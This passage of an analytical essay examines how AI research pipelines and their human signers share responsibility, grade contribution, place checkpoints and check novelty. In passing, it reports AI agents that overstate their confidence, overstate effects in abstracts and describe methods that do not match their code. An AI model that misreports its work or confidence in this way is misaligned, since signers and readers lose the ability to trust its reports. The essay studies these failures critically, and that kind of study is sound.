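Handing over every log would not be enough either. Lotz and Wenzel point out that records of an agent's reasoning and tool use are usually too long for anyone to review, and that a model's explanation of its output does not reliably reflect how it produced that output. They suggest building systems from modules that developers can validate separately, as a laboratory validates an analyser once against reference standards instead of rechecking it at every use. A developer could, for example, validate a module that gives every method the same computing budget, but somebody would still have to check that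 the agent used it and did so appropriately.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) extend these duties to the organisations that deploy agents. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they conclude that people can oversee a system effectively only if they know enough about what it can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. They want builders and deployers to share responsibility for making this possible, instead of leaving it to individual users. Their publisher, the research institute Data & Society, adds that approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake.

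Developers can provide much of the observation and control, but employers decide how much training people get and how many papers they must sign. An employer who expects a researcher to sign a new paper every day has in effect decided that nobody will check the code. Hosseini and colleagues want institutions to teach researchers how to detect bias and validate AI output. Lotz and Wenzel say institutions must create the conditions for effective oversight, and recommend that institutions organise regular exchanges where people share their experience of using agents.

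Proposals for funders are much less developed. Hosseini and colleagues discuss funding mainly as a decision that people might not want to automate fully. But the same reasoning applies to the terms of a grant. A funder that demands many papers and pays only for computing puts signers in much the same position as the Three Mile Island workers whose managers wanted valve tests done cheaply.

### Whether divided responsibility lets everyone escape

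The main objection to this view is that it lets everyone blame somebody else. The postdoc blames the guarantor, the guarantor blames the company, and the company points to its ethics statement. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Find the Gap* (2024) describes how modern organisations spread decisions so widely that the people involved are rarely answerable to those they harm. Under full responsibility, a reader with a complaint at least knows whom to ask. Some evidence also suggests that accountability improves checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation.

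How serious the objection is depends on whether the other authors remain liable when a team appoints a guarantor. Hosseini and colleagues want one contributor to be accountable for the AI-assisted content, but they leave that question open.

If the guarantor's liability replaces that of the other authors, the objection is largely right. The lab head could run the pipeline as fast as he liked, give the guarantor an hour to check each paper and keep most of the credit, because only the guarantor would answer for errors in the AI-assisted parts. He would also have a reason to appoint a junior person who rarely objects. The guarantor would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

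If the guarantor shares liability, each party has a specific duty that others can check afterwards. The guarantor is responsible for examining the baselines competently. The lab head is responsible for choosing her, giving her enough time and any decision to overrule her. The other authors are responsible for the parts they could judge and for any doubts they kept to themselves, and the company is responsible for what its software concealed. An investigator can find that one of them failed without clearing the rest, so none of them can use another's failure as a defence.

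Signers can share liability without being punished equally. All of them can keep the duty to investigate a complaint and correct the paper, as ICMJE already expects, while sanctions depend on what each person could reasonably have done. This also covers errors that everyone misses despite careful work. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society holds no one responsible and shares the loss. A paper would still need correcting, and its signers are the obvious people to do it.

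The company is the hardest party to hold accountable in this arrangement. A journal can retract the paper and a university can discipline its staff, but neither has much power over a software supplier whose terms make users responsible for verification. Until buyers insist on different terms, the people who signed the paper will tend to bear liability that the company ought to share.

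## The view that results and human contribution should be judged separately

Suppose somebody repeats the invented agent-memory study with equal computing power for both methods, and summaries still perform better. The finding would be true and useful, even though no person thought of the hypothesis, designed the experiments or wrote the paper. Supporters of the third view would publish it because of its evidence and state separately what people contributed.

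### Two judgments in one acceptance

Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of the AI Scientist, make the fullest case for this view in *Rethinking Publication*. They argue that publication has always certified both that a claim meets the field's standards and that a qualified person contributed enough to take credit for it. Reviewers could judge both at once because people wrote everything. An AI pipeline can now meet the standards without such a contribution, and in their view reviewers who accept the resulting paper have made no mistake.

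Peer reviewers mostly took the human contribution for granted, and under double-blind review they don't know the authors' names. This arguably strengthens the case for judging that contribution separately from the results, because nobody has been checking an assumption that AI pipelines have now made unsafe.

Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that progress on one goal of mathematics has usually meant progress on the others, but that heavy use of AI to pursue one or two goals could advance those without advancing the rest. A field might, for example, gain many correct theorems but very little understanding.

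Mathematics is also where separate judgment works best, because software can check a proof whoever wrote it. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) classify 24 AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication. They give each result one grade for how AI helped to find it and another for who or what verified the reasoning. One result is a proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which says roughly that no yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits reveals more about a noisy copy than a single bit does. AI systems produced the proof under high-level direction from Mahdavifar and Beirami, who later linked a version written for the proof checker Lean. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, but readers can rely on the proof without deciding how much credit Mahdavifar and Beirami deserve.

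AI agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and wrote the draft for Dimitris Papailiopoulos's paper on the deletion channel, a model of a line that loses some of the bits sent through it. Software can verify the numerical parts exactly, but Papailiopoulos has said that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning that connects the numbers to the channel, and they treat the result as provisional. Papailiopoulos's name on the paper can't substitute for that check, which supports judging the result by how it was verified rather than by who signed it.

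Some mathematicians would rather keep the two judgments together. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) lists among the field's values that specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. An advantage is that people who want the credit have a reason to check the results. Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he proposes crediting people who explain and integrate machine results over those who generate them.

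### Quality first, then a grade for the contribution

Lu, Karanjai and colleagues propose that reviewers first judge quality much as they do now, by asking whether the methods are sound, the evidence supports the claims and the statistics are correct. Reviewers would reject a paper that fails, regardless of its origin. Clear writing and thorough citation would be only minimum requirements, because AI pipelines can now produce both.

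Reviewers then grade the contribution by asking whether the best pipeline available at submission could have produced it from the problem statement and the earlier literature.

| Grade | What the work required | Example from computer science |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing beyond the reach of the best current pipeline | Adding a published technique to a published program and measuring the effect |
| B | Human judgment at identifiable stages that pipelines handle poorly | Noticing that part of a measured improvement is false, and redirecting the study |
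| C | A new framing that contradicts the field's consensus | The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which dropped a component that most researchers thought essential |

The grades describe the kind of thinking a paper required, not its value. A definitive replication would get an A, and a C paper could be wrong. The grades also apply to the work, not its authors, so a paper written entirely by hand still gets an A if a pipeline could have produced it. A fully automated paper that somehow met the standard for a C would get a C. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues accept this because the grade would still describe the science correctly, even though the credit would go to the wrong party. The grade therefore measures how hard the work is for machines, which is only a rough guide to what people contributed.

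To help reviewers, editorial boards would agree on sets of problems, and an independent body would run the best available pipelines on them, perhaps every three months. Journals and conferences would publish the top outputs in reserved slots, with full details of the methods. A reviewer considering an A would only have to compare the submission with those outputs. If a C is possible, at least one reviewer should know from experience what pipelines can do in the field. A paper's grade would not change as pipelines improve, because it reflects what was possible at the time.

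The C grade looks the least workable. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues write that the kind of insight it rewards is "only certifiable in retrospect", since most reviewers at the time would think it poorly supported. Yet reviewers would have to award the grade at submission, and they are told to choose C when unsure between B and C.

### An automated paper and a steered paper

Lu, Karanjai and colleagues apply the scheme to a hypothetical paper produced with almost no human input. A person gives a pipeline 50 papers and a prompt, and the pipeline finds gaps in the literature, ranks possible questions, picks one and carries out the study. The submission discloses all of this. Reviewers find the work sound and give it an A, and it goes into one of the slots reserved for papers that claim no human intellectual contribution.

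The example assumes that the methods and statistics are sound, but establishing that is the hard part. If the original memory paper went through the same process, reviewers should reject it for its unfair baseline before grading it. They could do that only with the configuration file, so the scheme would help them label the paper without making it easier to check.

Their example of a steered paper is about gate sizing, which means choosing the size of each logic gate on a chip to meet limits on speed and area. A language model proposes bounds for identifying designs that a search program can safely skip, and the pipeline reports a large reduction in search time. The researcher notices that some of the bounds ignore a hard limit such as the area budget, so the program has skipped valid designs and part of the reported reduction is false. She adds an independent check on every bound and has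 the pipeline repeat the analysis, separating real gains from false ones. The corrected paper can pass the quality assessment, and it gets a B because she recognized the problem.

The grade does not depend on how much a person steers the AI. A ten-thousand-token prompt that lists routine steps still results in an A, while a fifty-word prompt that identifies a specific anomaly can result in a B. A researcher who spent weeks repairing a pipeline's code might therefore get no recognition for that work.

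*AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a real study of starlight, would be harder to grade. The agents noticed that a magnesium signal in cool stars did not change steadily, and one of them challenged the interpretation. The human authors decided to keep the finding and explain what comparison would test it. Spotting an anomaly should earn a B, but here the agents spotted it and the human authors decided how to report it. If agents often spot the anomalies, fewer papers will qualify for a B.

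### Papers attributed to a system

Most journals refuse AI authors, so papers that name one have appeared elsewhere. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 48 papers accepted at Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, listed an AI model as first author, though people could be co-authors.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further and attributed five papers to "Autonomous Research Agents". Fujimura aimed to let the AI choose the question and to report every run, which rules out selecting among the finished papers. Fujimura set only a broad area, new technology applied to problems in society. This followed 13 development runs in which the wording of the area seemed to have a large effect on the topics.

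In each run, a coding agent using an OpenAI model wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, scored them and chose one. A second OpenAI model criticised the top five. The coding agent had 12 hours, not counting stops when it reached usage limits, to choose its question, do the study and draft the paper. A reviewer agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis and wrote a review, and the coding agent had two hours to respond. Nobody gave research advice after the start. Four of the papers used satellite data to study tree cover, crops or wetlands, and one was about temperature forecasts.

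The reviewer agent reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but asked for major revisions to four, mostly because of problems with the interpretation of the results. In the last run, scrambled satellite data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, yet the abstract presented the effect without applying the agent's own rule for such cases. The agent rewrote the paper to say that the effect had not been established. The reviewer agent did not check the final versions.

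Two outside models then reviewed each final paper twice, with access to the web but not to the code or data:

| | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Meta's Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overall score (out of 10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Workshop level | Yes in all 10 reviews | Yes in 3, borderline in 7 |
| Main track of a top venue | Borderline in 4, no in 6 | No in all 10 |

Both models gave correctness much higher scores than generality and clarity. Fujimura did not calibrate these verdicts against human decisions, so they are weak evidence that a human committee would accept the papers, especially since the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer was more lenient than human reviewers.

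The release is stronger evidence than the reviews. It includes the plans, the claims with their evidence, the reviews and responses, and the code, so readers can examine the papers without having to trust an author. Fujimura also reports departures from the registered plan, such as counting the pilot run after seeing three later results. But rerunning an agent's code cannot show that the satellite labels were right or that the interpretation was valid.

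Claude drafted the paper describing the project, but it has Fujimura's name on it. Fujimura decided its scope and claims, read the full text and directed the revisions. Within this one project, then, credit went to whoever had decided a paper's claims, and the system was credited with the five papers whose claims it had decided itself.

### Who corrects a paper with no human author

A reader who found an error in one of the five papers would probably write to Fujimura, whose account hosts them. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) put the name of an invented scholar, Rachel So, on more than ten AI-generated papers. It's less obvious whom to contact about errors in those papers, and the three researchers acknowledge that an AI system cannot accept corrections.

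Lu, Karanjai and colleagues reply that separating the two judgments does not abolish accountability. They describe four levels at which a person can vouch for a paper, and the level determines what that person answers for:

- an idea-originator supplies the question but does not claim to have verified the work
- an endorser reviews the output and accepts responsibility for its quality
- a co-director redirects the work at identifiable points
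- a full author has verified everything

This works for the gate-sizing paper, but a fully automated paper in a reserved slot might have nobody above the level of idea-originator.

Others would make the responsible person easier to find. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI authors and argues that each needs a structured link to the human operator. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) calls for standards that specify who must verify each AI contribution. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a paper whose mathematics came entirely from their agent Aletheia. They rate it "essentially autonomous", but because they believe only people can be accountable for a paper's contents, a person wrote and signed the final text.

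This seems the better arrangement because it keeps the label about origin separate from the judgment of the result and still gives readers someone to write to. If no one is willing to sign, the journal that chose to publish the paper could take on the duty to correct it.

### Whether authors can grade their own contribution

The Agents4Science conference asked authors to place each of four research stages in one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. Authors put every stage in the top AI band for 23.3% of complete submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more. They may be right, but the data are self-reported, and the conference had asked for AI-led research.

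Authors have a reason to understate AI's contribution where its use carries a stigma, while Feng and colleagues observe that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating it. Percentages are hard to interpret even when authors are honest. Tian and Narayanan point out that the split between human and AI work can differ depending on whether it is measured by hours worked, amount of text, number of proof steps or originality. They prefer descriptions of who did what, but these often lack detail too. For 11 of their 24 results, the public account had too little information to classify how AI had helped with the solution, and for 9 it was unclear who had checked the reasoning.

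Feng and colleagues also graded their own results, but they published "interaction cards" that list the main human prompts and AI responses, with links to the raw transcripts. The card for the Aletheia paper has three human queries and three correct answers, so outsiders can check the rating. Longer collaborations would be harder to summarise.

Lu, Karanjai and colleagues answer that their grades do not depend on honesty, because reviewers compare the work with what pipelines can do. In a serious dispute, a challenger could run the best pipeline of the time on the evidence then available and see whether it produces the same work. This should catch many inflated claims, although one failed run would not prove that a pipeline could not have produced the work.

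The reply is much weaker for a B. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues say that authors must identify the anomaly and the judgment that redirected the pipeline, because reviewers cannot infer these from the manuscript. If an agent had found the invalid bounds in the gate-sizing study, the researcher could still claim the discovery as her own, and reviewers would probably need the workflow record to detect the false claim.

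### Whether the label matters if the result is true

A doctor choosing a treatment wants to know whether it works. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues argue that such readers mainly need assurance of quality, whoever or whatever produced the research. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among editors, Xie similarly favours judging work on its merits, but only if authors are transparent and people own the intellectual work.

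The argument is convincing when the doctor already knows that the result is true. Usually she has only the paper, so it matters a great deal whether anyone competent checked it. She could not learn this from a grade of A, B or C, because a pipeline could have produced an A paper that three experts verified or one that nobody read. The level at which a person vouched for the work would be more useful to her, so journals that adopted the scheme ought to print it beside the grade.

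Where results come from can also affect how strong they are as combined evidence. In Fujimura's project, the system considered the same satellite dataset in all five runs, and four of the finished papers used it. A fault in that data could affect all four, so a reader who counted them as independent evidence would be overconfident. Knowing that one system wrote them would be a useful warning.

Even an accurate label may not reach the people who need it. Each of Rachel So's papers disclosed that she was an "AI scientist", but her Google Scholar profile did not make this obvious. A journal invited her to review a paper, apparently without realising she was an AI, and a bachelor's student cited her work in a thesis. Monperrus and colleagues think the student probably didn't know that an AI had written the cited work.

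## How much people should steer, and at which steps

People who vouch for an AI-drafted paper could approve everything the agents do or make only the few decisions that matter most. Both are forms of steering, which means making decisions that change what the pipeline does next. Steering usually happens at a checkpoint, where the pipeline stops until a person approves, rejects or redirects the work. Each extra checkpoint gives them another chance to catch a mistake but takes more of their time and attention.

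Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this trade-off as U(H, A) = CA(H, A) − CD(H, A), where H is the humans and A the agents. CA is how much better the team does than its best member would alone, and CD is what it loses by working together, such as the time people spend reading messages. A checkpoint is therefore worth adding only if it raises CA more than it raises CD. Of the 19 systems they classified, seven take human feedback mainly on the finished output, when it is too late to steer.

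### A trial of seven modes

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage pipeline that lets the user choose how often to step in. Three agents with different roles debate the hypotheses, and another three debate the results. When an experiment fails, the system either repairs it or drops the approach and returns to the hypotheses. Software compares the numbers in the draft with the recorded results and filters the citations.

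Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on ten machine-learning topics in each of seven modes. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as an acceptance. They calculated acceptance rates only over runs that produced a valid paper, which inflates the rates of modes that often fail. The last column below is based on all ten topics.

| Mode | Where people intervene | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, of valid papers | Accepted, of all ten topics |
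|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 (20%) |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 (50%) |
| CoPilot | Six targeted stages | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 (70%) |
| Thorough | Eight stages at phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 (30%) |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 (50%) |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 (30%) |
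| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 (30%) |

CoPilot remains the best mode after this correction, but its lead over Step-by-Step falls from 37.5 percentage points to two papers. The mean scores also leave out failed runs. If each missing paper counted as a 1, the lowest possible score, CoPilot's mean would fall to about 6.0, while Step-by-Step's would stay at 5.19. Gate-Only used 3 checkpoints to Step-by-Step's 23 and had as many papers accepted. This is probably the most useful result for a signer with little time.

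Approving more steps can lead to worse papers. Liu and colleagues explain that most of the interventions in Step-by-Step were plain approvals, which "add noise without information". In a small experiment, Emami and colleagues also found that a research agent did worse when it stopped to ask more questions. The agent scored 0.39 on ten tasks when it had no way to ask. When they encouraged it to ask, it asked once in all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When they made it ask before every action, it asked 92 times and scored 0.24. The replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so the experiment measured the effect of interruptions without any benefit from advice.

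### What early and late checkpoints repaired

CoPilot combines the Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment checkpoints, which fixed different problems. The early checkpoints made experiments feasible. For one topic, the guidance cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper with overstated claims, and the early checkpoints alone produced a mean score of only 4.28.

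Guidance at the late checkpoints brought the papers' claims and stated scope into line with the measurements. It led to some of the strongest individual papers, but four of the ten runs produced no valid paper, because late guidance cannot supply missing results. Across all modes, 13 of the 70 runs were invalid, and 11 of these stopped at the drafting stage, where the pipeline does not write a paper without usable results. The causes included missing software, datasets that would not load and designs too ambitious for the budget. An earlier check could have caught at least some of these problems.

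Compared with Full-Auto, the early checkpoints alone added 0.25 points to the mean score and the late ones alone added 1.05, but together they added 3.24. Perhaps careful claims raise the score much more when the experiment behind them is sound, but with ten topics, the larger combined gain could also be luck.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied timing more directly. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for tool-use, office and programming tasks, then supplied it at different points in the run. On the tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time if they never got the missing information, 78% if they got it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they got it at three tenths. By seven tenths the benefit had gone. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were worth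 supplying until about halfway. These were not research tasks, but clarifying the goal late should help less in research too, because the agent has already built a lot of work on the wrong one.

In the memory example, setting the computing budgets before the experiments ran would have taken a few minutes. Someone who noticed the unfair baseline only in the finished draft would have to rerun the experiments or withdraw the main claim.

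Some checkpoints are worth having even if they don't improve the paper's score. *NORA* (2026) describes a pipeline for spatial data science that pauses at nine points so that the system doesn't authorise irreversible decisions by itself. One of these pauses comes before it replaces real data with synthetic data. Whoever signs the paper should want to make that decision personally, because it changes what the paper is evidence of. In materials science, the system in *MatHarness* (2026) also records each human intervention by type, such as changing the goal or ruling out a method. Its case study lists nine approvals at points where the research could have gone different ways. Such a record could show an investigator which conclusions depended on a human decision.

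### Limits of the trial

Ten topics are too few to separate the modes reliably. If two modes were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step about 65% of the time, and one as large as its lead over Full-Auto about 7% of the time. These figures come from Fisher's exact test, which doesn't account for the modes sharing topics. Results also vary a lot between runs. In a separate test of the pipeline's components, the best of three Full-Auto runs on each topic averaged 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step, but only three of those ten papers reached the acceptance score.

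Human guidance also made less difference in a larger comparison. AI judges scored only the experiments and their analysis on 25 topics, giving CoPilot 0.648, Full-Auto 0.596 and the second version of the AI Scientist 0.419. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline's design explains most of its advantage over other systems.

The scoring of the seven-mode trial may also have favored some modes. For the one topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the scores came from the pipeline's own final quality check. If the other topics were scored the same way, CoPilot, Step-by-Step, Post-Experiment and Gate-Only received guidance at the stage that scored them. These four modes have the highest mean scores. The guidance may have improved the papers, but it may also have influenced the scores directly.

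AI reviewers can be generous too. *Agon* (2026), which describes another research pipeline, cites mean scores for NORA's papers of 7.73 from AI reviewers and 6.01 from human experts. An outside check of AutoResearchClaw found much worse results than the trial did. Nam and colleagues, who built ScientistTwo, ran four publicly released AutoResearchClaw papers through two automated reviewers, and neither accepted any of them. They do not say which modes produced the papers.

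A script, rather than live researchers, supplied the interventions, and modes that covered the same stage received the same guidance there. Step-by-Step therefore tested what happens when a pipeline receives many approvals. A researcher reading 23 outputs might notice a problem the script didn't cover, or might get tired and approve everything, so the trial can't settle whether close human supervision works.

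Even the number of interventions is unclear. The results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot could also pause at other stages when the system was uncertain, which might account for the 13 additional interventions in the text. If so, CoPilot used about two thirds as many interventions as Step-by-Step, and "six targeted checkpoints" greatly understates the work involved.

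### SmartPause and confident mistakes

These extra pauses come from SmartPause, which estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and pauses for the researcher to decide when the uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it and less often where they usually approve. This saves time if the researcher approved carefully, but if they approved without reading, the system will pause less often at stages that nobody has checked.

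SmartPause can also miss errors that the system is confident about. In the memory example, the planning agent left the computing budget unspecified, so it probably had no uncertainty about the budget to report. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately, but research on programming agents suggests that confident errors are common.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. Agents using GPT-5.2 Codex put the chance that a finished solution was correct at 73% on average, but only 35% were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a system that paused only when the estimate was below 70% would have missed most of the failures. Confidence often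 fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its benchmarks. Newer models may judge themselves better, and SmartPause may measure uncertainty differently.

Agents also tend to ask late. When Gulati and colleagues let models decide when to ask, Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value.

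Better instructions can improve such a system. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed tasks with overconfident estimates fell from 72% to 45%. A system can also pause for reasons other than doubt, as the one in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) does when the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions or when more work would add little. But an agent still has to recognise these points, which isn't necessary with a fixed checkpoint. Signers would therefore do well to have one fixed checkpoint for the experimental design and another for the main claims, and to treat SmartPause as an addition.

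### A manuscript owner with the power to refuse

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for writing applied-science papers that focuses more on who has authority than on saving time. Each paper has a "manuscript owner", who is accountable for it and decides what it may claim. AI reviewers can advise, but only the owner can approve anything. The workflow has eight mandatory gates, for the scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, disputed AI reviews, individual sections and final release. Each gate has conditions that block progress, such as an unsupported number or an unapproved section.

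The owner resembles the guarantor that Hosseini and colleagues proposed, but has explicit power to stop the paper. Jha and colleagues give the owner all the final decisions, so co-authors may have little reason to check anything.

The owner makes far more than eight decisions across the eight gates, because the section gate applies to every section and the owner must approve each substantive claim along with a link to its evidence. In practice, this is closer to Step-by-Step than to CoPilot, which has six checkpoints. Unlike in Step-by-Step, the owner has something specific to look for each time, so a conscientious owner would do more than click "approve".

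It is unclear whether this would have saved the memory paper. The method gate blocks any "unverified implementation detail", which might have led the owner to ask for the missing configuration file. But every number in the paper came from a real experiment, and no gate requires comparisons to be fair, so an owner who followed only the list could have approved the paper.

The evidence for Paper Pilot is still thin. Jha and colleagues asked two models to write literature reviews on subtopics that the supplied papers did not cover. The models invented up to 25% of their citations without Paper Pilot's drafting rules and none with the rules. This supports the rules, but no person approved anything during the test, so it is not evidence that owners catch errors.

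### Collaboration or full autonomy

The case for steering is stronger if agents cannot do good science alone. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents cannot do so in the natural sciences, though it accepts that they are already useful collaborators. It exempts mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. A new battery material, by contrast, may take months to make, and the measurements then need interpretation.

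They give four main reasons:

- AI draws researchers towards problems that are easy to measure, and people still have to judge which problems matter.
- Published papers leave out failed attempts and much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work, so models cannot learn these from the literature.
- Training models on human preferences pushes their ideas towards the consensus.
- Benchmarks mostly reward single correct answers, while real research means changing course when an experiment goes wrong.

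Bisht and colleagues tested the third point by asking 12 leading models to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. For materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and one hypothesis from each of ten models contained only 3.6. On the fourth point, they cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases. If they are right, people should concentrate on choosing the problem, widening the range of hypotheses and interpreting surprising results. Asking a second AI model for ideas would be a poor substitute for their input.

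One piece of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Bianchi and colleagues for a "controlled study" in which quality declined under full automation. This appears to be the Agents4Science conference, where nobody assigned papers to different levels of automation. The conference accepted about four fewer almost entirely AI-made papers than would have matched their share of submissions. Papers that were mostly AI-made at every stage did about as well as the rest, making up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances.

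ScientistTwo is the best case for full autonomy. It improved on the original human methods by 25.2% on average, although the median improvement was only 7.7%. The Stanford automated reviewer accepted 72.1% of its papers, compared with 76.3% of a sample of papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. That reviewer gave the FARS papers much higher scores than the human panel did, so the human evaluation of ScientistTwo is more informative. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 ScientistTwo papers with human-written ones and rated them equal overall. They slightly preferred the methods in the human papers and preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks. The 33 papers came from 38 problems, and the reviewers did not see the five failures.

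ScientistTwo also suggests that full automation can achieve more than AutoResearchClaw's Full-Auto mode does. A ScientistTwo paper costs about $3,765 and takes two to three days, while an AutoResearchClaw run costs $3 to $15 in model use. Much of the extra money pays for repeated experiments and criticism by other agents. In a test on 49 problems, one round of simulated review with follow-up experiments raised the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate from 49.0% to 73.5%. A second round brought no further gain. Machine criticism can apparently replace some of the human input used in CoPilot, at least when an automated reviewer's acceptance rate is the measure.

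These results contradict Bisht and colleagues less than they seem to. ScientistTwo works in machine learning, where an experiment can produce results within hours, and it starts from a problem that people have already solved well enough to publish. Bisht and colleagues still class a system as a collaborator if people specify the problem, so ScientistTwo would count as one even though its developers call it fully autonomous. Bisht and colleagues' claim that better scaffolding (the tools and critic agents around a model) will not close the gap looks doubtful for machine learning, but the ScientistTwo results don't test that claim for laboratory work.

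For machine learning, the argument that people must steer to get a good paper is getting weaker, but signers still need to know what they are signing. In the same test, 11 of the 49 papers described a method that did not match their code until another agent compared the two and corrected the text. A person who signs such a paper without checking it themselves is trusting that agent to have found every mismatch.

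## Who can judge whether the work is new

Even when the experiments are sound and the text matches the code, somebody has to decide whether to call the result new. "Novel" can mean four things, and a literature search tests only some of them.

| Claim | In the memory example | What a literature search can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published the same result | No earlier paper reports that summaries beat full transcripts | Disprove the claim by finding such a paper, but never prove it |
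| The idea is not an earlier one in new words | No earlier method does the same thing under another name | Disprove the claim if the search finds the paper and the reader sees past the wording |
| The difference from earlier work matters | Storing summaries changes how people should build agents | Supply the papers to compare, but not the judgment |
| The idea came from the authors | The people or agents credited with the idea thought of it | Show that a public source existed, but not whether anyone used it |

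A paper can pass one of these tests and fail another. If two groups make the same discovery independently, each had the idea itself, but only one was first. A trivial variation on a known method may be unpublished but unimportant. Where the idea came from matters even if nobody wants credit for an AI-drafted paper, because the credit may belong to someone outside the project.

### How an automated novelty check works

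Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe the check in a pipeline for writing research proposals that Si and colleagues released in 2024:

1. A language model writes search queries for Semantic Scholar, using the results of each round to write the next queries. It stops after 100 papers or ten rounds.
2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten closest.
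3. The model compares the proposal with each of the ten papers, one at a time, and decides whether the two are substantially similar.
4. The pipeline discards the proposal if they are.

This removed only about 1% of proposals. Nam and colleagues describe ScientistTwo, which ranks its ideas by novelty score and uses an agent to keep adding higher-scoring ones until the pool is full.

The search can miss earlier work that used different words. If a paper from two years ago called summary-based memory "dialogue compression", queries about summaries might not find it. The database may also lack the earlier work, for example because it is a thesis or is not in English. Comparing a proposal with one paper at a time can also miss overlap, because a proposal that combines three known methods may not look very similar to any one of them.

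The model may also be judging its own idea. In the 2024 pipeline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and judged the proposals. To find the weakest step, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked both models to detect the copying.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
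| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised the source when given it, so the main problem was finding it. Assuming they recognised sources equally well in the first two tests, Claude's searches found the right paper about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. On a smaller set of 36 proposals, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none.

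These searches had half the usual number of rounds, so the full check might do better. But each disguised proposal had a single source, which is easier to detect than a mixture. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test didn't measure how often the models would wrongly reject a new idea.

Ranking ideas by novelty can make a missed source more harmful. If the search misses an idea's source, the idea looks as new as one that has no source. It then ranks above ideas whose closest prior work the search did find, and the pipeline is more likely to turn it into a paper.

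Today's models search much better than those in the 2024 pipeline, but Kong and colleagues concluded in mid-2026 that frontier models still "fail to judge novelty reliably".

### Experts who assumed there was a source

In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, human experts rated AI-generated proposals as more novel than human-written ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 researchers in language processing to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the source.

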